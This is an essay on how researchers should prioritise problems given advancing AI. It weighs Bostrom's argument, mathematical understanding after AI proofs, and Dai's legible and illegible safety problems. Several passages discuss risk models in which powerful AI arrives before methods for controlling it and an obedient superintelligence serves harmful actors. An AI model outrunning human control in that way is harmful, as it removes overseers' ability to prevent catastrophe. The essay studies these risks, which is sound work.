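Thurston thought people had stopped working on foliations because his papers assumed a background that few readers shared, not because the field had run out of good questions. He had thought other people wanted answers, but he realised that they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for theorems of their own. He believed neighbouring subjects would have advanced much faster if people had kept working on foliations.

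When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he instead concentrated on teaching his ways of thinking, and sent notes to about 1,200 people. He was slow to publish all the theorems he could prove, which left room for others to find proofs and receive credit, and this time the subject thrived.

This is one man's explanation of two episodes in his career. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked the essay, replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a mathematician "of extraordinary power" should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Informal explanations may be enough for someone like Thurston, while other people need every step. *As Thurston Says*, a critique of how scholars quote the essay, reviews evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their practice are diverse and unstable. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and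 the future of research in mathematics*, also doubts that mathematicians agree on whether their goal is to foster understanding or to discover new mathematics.

Thurston's essay also supports part of Bostrom's argument. When a group of mathematicians advances with a set of ideas, he wrote, one person or another will "almost inevitably" prove the theorems in its path. He compared the person who proves a theorem first to the player who scores the goal in a soccer match. Thurston and Bostrom could therefore agree that this person often makes the proof available only slightly sooner. Thurston would add that the group has also produced understanding, which the date of the proof doesn't measure.

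### Proofs that nobody can explain

According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that mathematicians have many goals and had never needed to choose between them. Someone who solved a hard problem also understood it better and helped build a community with others working on it. AI can now achieve one of these goals at the expense of the rest. In another talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao gives the example of training. A research project makes the people who do it better at solving problems, but nobody had to state this as a goal when people did the work.

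The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) describes the stages Tao sees in solving a problem. Somebody proves a result, verifies the proof, and then explains it. Other mathematicians accept the result and use it, and eventually it reaches a textbook. AI is already good at proof and verification. But engineers and physicists read textbooks, not the latest papers, so Tao thinks the most valuable applications come only after the last stage.

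Tao warned that mathematics was very close to having a major result that no human could understand or explain. Four months later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came close to being such a result, since Rubinstein's explanation of it is still incomplete.

The calculation of time gained changes if a good explanation comes long after the proof. Suppose a researcher could prove a theorem and explain it clearly by year 4. If she does nothing, AI will prove it in year 6, but nobody will explain it well until year 16. Proving it herself would bring the theorem forward by two years and people's understanding of it by twelve, which is three years of understanding for each of her four years of work. If she instead worked on something else until year 6 and then spent two years explaining the AI's proof, people would understand it in year 8. She would bring understanding forward by eight years,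 or four for each year she spent.

Someone who cares most about understanding may therefore do better to explain AI's proofs than to race against AI. Gowers similarly thinks that if one person gets an AI to solve an important problem and another works out how to explain the solution, the second should get most of the credit. This would be a big change. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis complains that mathematicians have long given the best jobs to whoever proved the hardest theorems, and he quotes the number theorist G. H. Hardy, who dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds". A medallist who defends her career on the grounds that it advanced understanding has to show that it did, because her medal is mainly evidence that she proved theorems.

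Gowers worries most about the survival of mathematical culture. He imagines that, in a world without AI, a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. The libraries would be intact, but nobody would know what to do with the books, and reviving the tradition would take decades. He then imagines that AI removes people's motivation to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, the literature might be far larger, but with no community of people who understood it.

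The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) expresses the same fear more formally. A working group of mathematicians and other scholars published it in June, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration counts communities' understanding and judgement among the products of mathematics, and warns that automation may permanently destroy some of that understanding. It suggests that mathematicians choosing their tools should consider whether preserving these values is "worth a delay in obtaining results". Bostrom would ask how long the delay would be and which results it would affect, but he has little reason to disagree when a problem has no deadline.

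Gowers attended the workshop that led to the declaration but didn't sign it, because he was less certain than its drafters about several points. He also doubts his own suggestion that future mathematicians could write books about AI's discoveries, since AI might one day write an ideal textbook for each reader.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is more hopeful. Understanding AI reports that he imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with guides who can find and explain any proof. He thinks mathematicians who entered it would be "unbelievably excited" and would get to work at once, asking about their favourite problems until they understood the answers.

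Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, describe what such work might involve. They want mathematicians to interpret and connect what AI produces, repair and formalise the existing literature, and develop new kinds of exposition. Universities would judge candidates less by their papers and more by talks, discussion and oral examinations. They give mathematics four functions: discovering truths, providing tools, being part of human culture and developing people's minds. The first two fit Bostrom's account fairly well. They call the cultural function "irreducibly human" and say it would need mathematicians even if AI made most of the discoveries.

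### Three claims in one objection

People who object that research is for understanding often conflate three claims: that understanding is valuable in itself, that only human effort can produce it, and that a research community that stops cannot easily start again.

Bostrom can accept that understanding is valuable in itself, since he grants that some questions are worth answering for their own sake. If people understand a theorem ten years later than they could have, they lose ten years of understanding it. That loss is real, but he can count it in b × d as he would any other delayed benefit and compare it with what the same researcher could do elsewhere.

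A mathematician considering leaving the field for ten years may also count her own loss, since she cannot get those years of mathematics back. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, writes that most mathematicians are drawn to the subject because they enjoy thinking, and that they are driven by the moments when they can get lost in a problem. But she may lose this pleasure even if she stays because, as Avigad notes, it is hard to find the motivation to struggle with a question that ChatGPT can answer in seconds.

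The claim about human effort is partly true. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the residue of mathematical work and understanding its product. He says people cannot copy understanding from one another, so each reader has to remake it. But remaking an idea is different from discovering it. Millions of students have understood calculus without inventing it, and the mathematicians in Litt's library would work hard without proving anything new. A machine's answer can lead to the same understanding if people are willing to work through it later.

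People who search for a proof learn which approaches fail and why, and they might not learn this if an AI finds the proof for them. Tao complains that current AI tools are very opaque about how they reach their results. A later system might record its failures and explain them well. Even then, studying them may be worse training than making your own attempts, although nobody has measured how much worse.

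The claim about restarting is the most serious for Bostrom because it means that people can lose more understanding than a community would have produced during the delay. Suppose a community produces one unit of understanding a year. If it stops for ten years and then resumes at full strength, people lose 10 units. If it instead recovers steadily over the next thirty years, they lose 15 more, or 25 in total. If it never recovers, they lose everything it would have produced. When Bostrom proposes postponing some questions "for a little while", he assumes that somebody will be able and willing to take them up again.

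This worry would remain even if a successor could answer the questions. *Mathematics and AI* (2026), an essay from Oxford's computer science department, argues that AI threatens the human infrastructure for understanding mathematical truth, though not the truth itself, which simply exists. A superintelligence might be a superb teacher, and Gowers's revival could then take much less than decades. The revival could still fail if too few people wanted to learn.

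Mathematicians have partly revived abandoned fields several times. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), Thurston regretted that people had abandoned foliations, and the 1976 paper that supposedly ended work in the field contained a call for more. Decades later, the French mathematician Gaël Meigniez returned to Thurston's ideas and obtained unexpected results, including a proof that a theorem about foliations in three dimensions has no counterpart in higher dimensions.

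Invariant theory, which studies the features of an equation that stay the same when its variables change, declined for longer. The decline is often blamed on David Hilbert, who solved the field's main problem around 1890. In *The Death of a Mathematical Theory* (1966), the sociologist Charles Fisher put more weight on the specialists' failure to train successors. In the 1960s David Mumford revived much of the subject in a new form, using ideas from Hilbert's papers.

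Both subjects recovered at least in part because mathematicians in neighbouring fields could still read the old work. Gowers's pandemic would remove those mathematicians too. Losing one specialism for thirty years is therefore a much smaller risk than losing all of mathematics, and we can't tell from evidence about one specialism how long mathematics would take to recover.

### What a few departures would do

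A few mathematicians moving to other work would hardly affect mathematics as a whole, but it might damage a small specialism. Suppose each expert in a field independently has an even chance of training a successor before retiring. With ten experts, the chance that none of them does is about 0.1%, and it rises to 0.2% if one leaves. With three experts, one departure raises it from 12.5% to 25%. A mathematician thinking of leaving should therefore count the people who could teach what she knows, rather than everyone in her department.

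If very few other people understand her subject, a researcher can reduce the damage before she leaves by writing down and teaching what she knows. Group theorists have faced this problem with the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The original proof filled thousands of pages in hundreds of papers, and most of the people who understood it were growing old. Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a complete version in one place. The first volume appeared in 1994, and the series was still unfinished three decades later. A smaller subject might need only a year of writing notes and teaching, as Thurston did for three-dimensional spaces.

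Researchers don't usually abandon a field when it loses a leading figure, and in the life sciences the death of a star scientist tended to draw newcomers in. But people left Thurston's field while he was still working in it, because they thought he would leave them nothing to do. AI's effect on a field may be more like Thurston's than like that of a colleague's resignation.

A famous mathematician's departure might also persuade others to leave the field or never enter it. Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026) includes a letter from an aspiring researcher who knows that understanding is the most important aim but fears that AI will soon make people useless. Students like this one may see a medallist's move as confirmation of that fear. If ten gifted students stay away for each medallist who leaves, the shift is no longer marginal.

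But those students are already hearing the same message elsewhere. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) recounts that in September the mathematician Ken Ono told about 150 students and researchers at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Training has become harder too. Gowers, whom Häggström quotes in *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, points out that supervisors used to start students on fairly gentle problems, which AI can now solve. Tao adds, in a comment reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog (2026), that AI users are mining good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion", and that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas in case somebody uses AI to finish them first. One more resignation would add little to pressures this large.

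If mathematical culture is about to die out, though, keeping it alive is an urgent problem in Bostrom's sense, because the work loses much of its value once the last teachers have gone. A mathematician who accepts his argument could reasonably choose this over AI safety if she is much better at it. She would then focus on teaching, exposition and training, and would have little reason to spend ten years working alone on a famous conjecture. She would also have to consider that a lapsed tradition might take decades to revive, whereas a catastrophe that killed everyone would end mathematics along with everything else.

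### Working out one's own view

The case for understanding is stronger in some parts of philosophy than in mathematics. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills imagines a woman who hears from a reliable friend that eating meat is wrong and simply believes it. Even if the friend is right, the woman doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, and may not know what to think about a slightly different case. Someone who accepts a superintelligence's verdict on how to live would be in the same position.

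A good successor could explain its reasons to a person and answer her objections, and she could work through them until the view was her own. So the value of understanding doesn't by itself rule out waiting. But a person who puts off a question about how to live from the age of 50 to 60 has to live those ten years without her best answer to it. It doesn't help her if somebody else has reached the right view, because another person's understanding can't replace hers. The evidence about multiple discovery suggests that a mathematician's proof is replaceable, but it has no bearing on this kind of value.

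However, most of the research Bostrom wants a few philosophers to postpone is not a search for personal guidance. A metaphysician who studies whether numbers exist can delay her next book without living any worse in the meantime. If she works out what she believes by writing the book, she loses something nobody else can supply. But the loss is mainly hers, and she can weigh it against what she might do for other people.

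Philosophy may be easier to restart than mathematics, since philosophers still learn by reading texts that are centuries old. Much of Aristotle's work was unavailable in Latin for hundreds of years, until scholars translated it in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. But they had Arabic commentaries by Ibn Rushd and others to help them, so the tradition had survived elsewhere. Neighbouring fields survived the decline of invariant theory in much the same way.

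A lapse would also do more harm in philosophy because no program can check a philosophical argument. People would need enough practice in philosophy to tell a successor's good arguments from merely persuasive ones. A few departures from a profession of many thousands wouldn't destroy that ability. But far fewer philosophers study how to judge arguments from a mind cleverer than their own, and they should stay, because people will need their work as soon as such a mind exists.

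## How ranking problems by urgency can go wrong

A researcher can accept all of Bostrom's premises, carefully separate urgent problems from those that can wait, and still choose badly. At worst, she solves an urgent problem and leaves everyone in more danger than before.

### When an earlier answer does harm

The economist Matt Clancy, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave an example in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Suppose better peer review, which is not dangerous in itself, makes science 10% faster, so that after ten years it is a year ahead. A cheap method of genetic engineering then arrives in year nine instead of year ten. If AI that can defend people against engineered viruses still arrives in year ten, terrorists can make such viruses for a year before anyone has the defence.

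Bostrom warns that some technical work on AI may do harm. His warning concerns a similar gap, between the arrival of powerful machines and the arrival of methods for controlling them. Suppose the machines would arrive in year 10 and the control methods in year 11. If a result brings the machines forward by two years and the methods by one, they arrive in years 8 and 10. The control methods come a year earlier, but the period without control grows from one year to two.

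Christiano's work on learning from human preferences may be a real case, since chatbots that follow instructions are much easier to sell than chatbots that don't. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen says that he and many others have argued that some alignment work plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he adds that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it obeyed someone like the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult.

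One reply is that safety research also has lasting benefits. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models it as a growing stock of knowledge that lowers the danger from every later system. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts numbers on a similar model, in which a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. On these assumptions, a method that adds a year's worth of safety knowledge but brings powerful AI forward by six months still yields a net gain of about half a year of safety research. It does more harm than good only if it brings AI forward by more than a year.

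The 64% is an assumption, not a measurement. The model also treats safety knowledge as a single quantity, so progress on one problem can make up for neglecting another. That would be wrong if any one of several separate problems could cause a catastrophe.

### Problems that leaders can and cannot see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, distinguishes legible from illegible safety problems in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, until the problem is solved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they may go ahead without a solution.

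If leaders will wait to deploy an AI until every legible problem is solved, solving one early doesn't make the deployed AI safer, because the AI would have had the solution anyway. The early solution only brings deployment forward, which leaves less time to work on the illegible problems.

Refrigerators are an older example of a visible danger hiding another. Many early ones used ammonia, a poisonous gas whose leaks were obviously dangerous. Manufacturers replaced it with CFCs, which seemed safe but turned out decades later to damage the ozone layer. Nielsen cites the change as a case of the market reducing a risk, though not eliminating it.

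Researchers who rank problems by urgency can easily make Dai's mistake. A mathematician who looks for a problem with a clear deadline may well find one that companies must solve before they can deploy their next system. The formula Δp × S treats the deadline as fixed, but her solution would move it by letting the companies deploy sooner.

Whether she does harm depends on whether leaders would wait to deploy. Suppose a catastrophe follows if a company deploys AI with either of two problems unsolved. Its leaders know about problem A, which somebody else would solve in year 10. They don't know about problem B, which researchers have a 40% chance of solving by year 8 and a 50% chance by year 10.

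| What happens | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|
| She solves A in year 8 and the company deploys | 40% |
| She doesn't, and the company waits until year 10 | 50% |
| She doesn't, and the company deploys in year 8 anyway | 0% |

Her work raises the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points if the company would have waited and lowers it by forty if it wouldn't have. So her work is harmful on balance only if the chance that the company would have waited is above 80%. If leaving A unsolved caused a catastrophe only a quarter of the time, the last figure in the table would be 30% and the threshold would fall to 50%.

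Several of Dai's readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot praised Hitler in the "MechaHitler" incident. Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if everyone could see that it had a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai answered that his argument still applies to whichever safety problems do hold up deployment. That is true, but if few problems do, the argument counts against much less safety research than it first seems to.

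Another reader distrusted any argument that people shouldn't improve something because others will respond badly. Dai replied that people who make AI more powerful could use the same defense, since their work also does harm only if others deploy it too early. He also considers a reply from Christiano, which he paraphrases as saying that researchers may need to solve legible problems, such as aligning today's models, to learn how to solve the less legible ones.

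*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that much safety research helps only if someone can stop or steer AI development. A test that shows a system is dangerous prevents no harm if the owner deploys the system anyway, so theorists working on such tests need leaders who would wait. Work on removing the danger does the most good when leaders would go ahead despite the warning.

Dai recommends making illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. His list in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes the concentration of power that could follow if advanced AI systems coordinate very well, and the need for AI to be good at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research. A sceptical reader suspected people neglect many such problems for good reason, and thought an AI that accepts correction could deal with most of them later. If so, most of these problems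 can wait, even if few people understand them.

Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, yet he felt bad when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to do so. He developed the argument after wondering why. A reader suggested that Carlsmith could make illegible problems legible to Anthropic's staff, and Dai agreed. He also warned that once leaders understand a problem, a researcher should consider moving to one they still don't see, although she will probably face pressure to stay, both from her employer and for the sake of her career.

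### Crowded problems

An urgent problem that is safe to solve may already have enough people. Suppose the value of work on a problem grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much. With n researchers, an urgent problem yields 100 × √n units of value and a deferrable one yields 10 × √n. If 2,500 people work on the urgent problem and four on the deferrable one, the next researcher adds

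- 100 × (√2,501 − √2,500) = 1.0 unit to the urgent problem
- 10 × (√5 − √4) = 2.4 units to the deferrable problem.

She does more than twice as much good on the deferrable problem, even though the urgent one is ten times as valuable for any given number of researchers. The best division puts about 100 people on the urgent problem for each person on the deferrable one, so about 25 of these 2,504 researchers should work on the deferrable problem. Bostrom's phrase "at the margin" allows for this, but someone with only a ranked list would keep sending people to the problem at the top.

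Returns could fall faster or more slowly than this. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that half of what a company learns about safety requires no dedicated computing and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing devoted to safety, so quadrupling that share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. One reader of *Superintelligence 29* expected AI safety research to reach diminishing returns quickly because human-level AI was still some way off. The reader thought funding hadn't reached that point but wanted people to keep checking what each additional researcher achieved. Such checks matter more with cheap automated researchers, which can crowd a well-defined problem within hours.

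Problems also become crowded because people recognise they are urgent. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes how US funding for infectious disease research rose sharply after AIDS appeared, and again when officials began to fear bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5% of new academic papers concerned COVID-19. A researcher who waits until everyone agrees that a problem is urgent will therefore start work on it at the same time as many others.

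The square-root rule probably fails for very small groups. Clancy suspects that a new field needs a critical mass of people to get going. If so, a fifth researcher on a neglected problem may achieve little until a tenth joins, and she might do better to recruit others than to start working on the problem herself.

### If AI takes thirty years

Suppose a number theorist expects superintelligence in three years. If two years of retraining would leave her a third as productive in AI safety as she was in mathematics, retraining would be worthwhile only if safety work were at least nine times as valuable. She therefore skips the training, gives up her post and writes tests for current AI models. The tests may help if she is right about the date, but if superintelligence takes thirty years, those models will soon be obsolete, and she will have neither a post nor a thorough knowledge of her new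 subject. Over thirty years, retraining would have been worthwhile if safety work were only 3.2 times as valuable as mathematics.

The opposite plan, working on a theory that will take twenty years to build, can fail just as badly. If superintelligence arrives in three years, the researcher may have nothing useful to offer.

A group can protect itself by preparing for both early and late AI. Suppose 100 researchers divide themselves between work that helps only if AI comes in three years and work that helps only if it comes in thirty. If AI comes on the date they prepared for, n researchers produce 10 × √n units of value. Three years is twice as likely as thirty.

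| Division between three years and thirty | Value if it takes three years | Value if it takes thirty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 0 | 67 |
| 80 and 20 | 89 | 45 | 75 |
| 50 and 50 | 71 | 71 | 71 |

Having 80 people prepare for the early date and 20 for the late one has the highest expected value. The last 20 people would add only 11 units by preparing for the early date, but 45 by preparing for the late one. The group should therefore divide its efforts even if its members are not risk-averse.

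An individual doesn't have to divide her career in the same way, and she would probably do both plans badly if she split each week between them. She can join whichever side is short of people with her skills. A patient 28-year-old could take on the slow theory, while an experienced programmer could work on next year's systems. They can cooperate this way without agreeing about when superintelligence will arrive.

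How productive the research will be is also uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that needs 18 months to develop its AI at full speed and may delay by up to 12 more. The extra year is valuable only if safety research done in that time reduces risk, and nobody knows how much it would. Researchers who relied on the same method could therefore all fail, even if they had predicted the date correctly.

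### Ranking one's own field first

In the 2014 comments on *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, a critic suspected that Bostrom had largely chosen the priorities himself. Häggström replied that Bostrom only wanted to attract a few talented people to a subject he considered very important, not to direct science. The critic did not object to people having opinions about which research matters, but asked why this proposal was better than prioritizing computational mathematics, an idea he thought Häggström opposed. Häggström answered that he doubted a big push for AI research in general was wise, and that the problem was how little of it concerned safety.

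Häggström's answer removes the worry about power but not the worry about bias. Anyone can ignore Bostrom, and if he is wrong, only the few people he persuades will waste their time. But those people still have reason to ask whether his ranking is sound, because he put strategic analysis and capacity building at the top and he directed an Oxford institute that did both. This doesn't show that he is wrong. He may have built the institute because he already thought this work mattered most.

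Nielsen suggests two ways such rankings can go wrong. Experts build intuitions over thousands of hours of training, and he suspects that many economists dismiss catastrophic risks because they have less sense than physicists of what is physically possible. He also wonders how much people worry about a risk because others are discussing it. In 2002, when Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, partly as a defence against nanotechnology, many people were publicly worried about nanotechnology and fewer about superintelligence. By 2024, more people were publicly worried about superintelligence than about nanotechnology.

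A mathematician is likely to think that the most urgent problem in AI safety is the one that most resembles mathematics. She could ask people from other fields to apply Bostrom's criteria without telling them her own ranking. If the engineers all rank engineering problems first and the lawyers all rank legal problems first, she should trust her own ranking less.

Clancy tested an assumption his own job depended on. He ran a programme for improving science and had been frustrated that anyone doubted faster science was good. He then built a model that could have shown he was wrong, in which case Open Philanthropy might have moved money from his programme to something unrelated, such as farm animal welfare.

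### Plans that work in many scenarios

Bostrom's readers disagree about his preference for robustly positive work. Suppose a safe project would do 3 units of good in every scenario, while a risky one has an even chance of doing 20 units of good or 10 of harm. The risky project would do 5 units of good on average, so someone who wants to do as much good as possible should apparently choose it. A preference for robustness favours the safe project instead.

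A reader of *Superintelligence 29* thought this preference sounded like ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, even if they have no reason to think red is less likely in the second urn. The reader considered ambiguity aversion usually undesirable, but pointed out that the preference would make sense if people tend to overestimate the benefits of their plans and underestimate the harms, although Bostrom hadn't made that case.

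A small bias is enough to reverse the choice in the example. If the risky project has a 40% chance of success instead of 50%, it is worth

0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 units,

which is less than the safe project's 3. The same mistake about which scenario is likely wouldn't affect the safe project at all.

Choosing among many options creates a similar error even for someone whose estimates are unbiased. Suppose a researcher considers ten projects that are each worth 3 units, and her estimates are typically wrong by 2 units in either direction. On average, the highest of her ten estimates will be about 6. She will choose that project and get about half of what she expected. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

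The best correction is to reduce each estimate according to how unreliable it is, and then compare the projects as usual. Someone who could do this accurately wouldn't need a separate rule about robustness. Few people can, so the rule is a reasonable substitute. But it is a poor reason to reject a project whose expected value is still much higher than the others' after a large correction.

### Ideas that reverse a conclusion

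Bostrom calls an idea a crucial consideration if it could substantially change people's views, for example by showing that an apparently helpful project does harm. Dai's argument is one if he is right about how leaders behave. Christiano's reply would then be another, since it could show that work on legible problems is helpful after all. Someone who discovers one crucial consideration should therefore be slow to act as if there were no others left to find.

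Suppose a researcher thinks a project will do 10 units of good, but there is a 30% chance that an idea nobody has had yet would show it does 10 units of harm. The project's expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 units. If she could find out first, she would go ahead only when the project was good, and her expected value would be 0.7 × 10 = 7 units. Looking for the idea is therefore worth up to 3 units of delay and effort. This is why Bostrom ranks strategic analysis so highly, but the search should stop when further delay and effort would outweigh the possible gain, which can happen if it takes years.

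Nobody knows how many such ideas remain. Dai was struck that in two or three decades of discussion, nobody seemed to have written down his argument, although it takes only a few steps. One reader replied that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had presented the core of it in a 2023 talk. Another thought people should consider themselves clueless about which interventions reduce AI risk. Dai partly agreed, but he thinks stopping AI development is the option least likely to have unforeseen complications, because it changes the world least.

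A reader of *Superintelligence 29* asked how to look for ideas that contradict one's firmest beliefs without taking every crackpot theory seriously. One answer is to start with ideas that would change the decision and are easy to check. Our researcher can ask a few company employees what is holding up their next release. She would learn more about Dai's argument that way than from months of thinking about it alone.

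### Can anyone steer science?

If nobody can influence which advances come first, even a perfect ranking is useless. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he argued that useful and harmful techniques lay so close together that it was "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Military secrecy might keep them apart for half a decade, he wrote, and any other separation would probably break down within ten years. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

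Clancy also distinguishes between policies that speed up science as a whole and decisions about particular projects. Better peer review or easier immigration for scientists helps dangerous research along with the rest. He finds that the value of such policies depends heavily on whose forecasts of engineered pandemics one accepts. In a forecasting tournament, specialists' estimates implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as did those of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. On the specialists' figures, faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of life at today's level. On the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans toward, the threshold is about 20,000 to 100,000 years.

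Unlike someone who can only speed up everything, a researcher who chooses her own problem can avoid work that looks dangerous. She may still find it hard to tell what is dangerous. Nielsen points out that a shield against nuclear missiles seems purely defensive, but many analysts feared that President Reagan's proposed shield would make an American first strike more likely, by protecting the United States from retaliation. He has heard well-informed people call brain–computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. He recommends regularly asking for independent judgements from varied sources, since the answer can change.

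Nielsen thinks society already steers technology well when a product's dangers quickly and visibly harm its customers. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, and other manufacturers soon learned to build much safer aircraft. Markets do far worse when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or falls on other people, as it would in many AI catastrophes. Few people have a commercial reason to solve such problems, so a researcher willing to give up money or prestige can add most by working on them. But she will get little feedback, and may work for years without learning whether she is helping.
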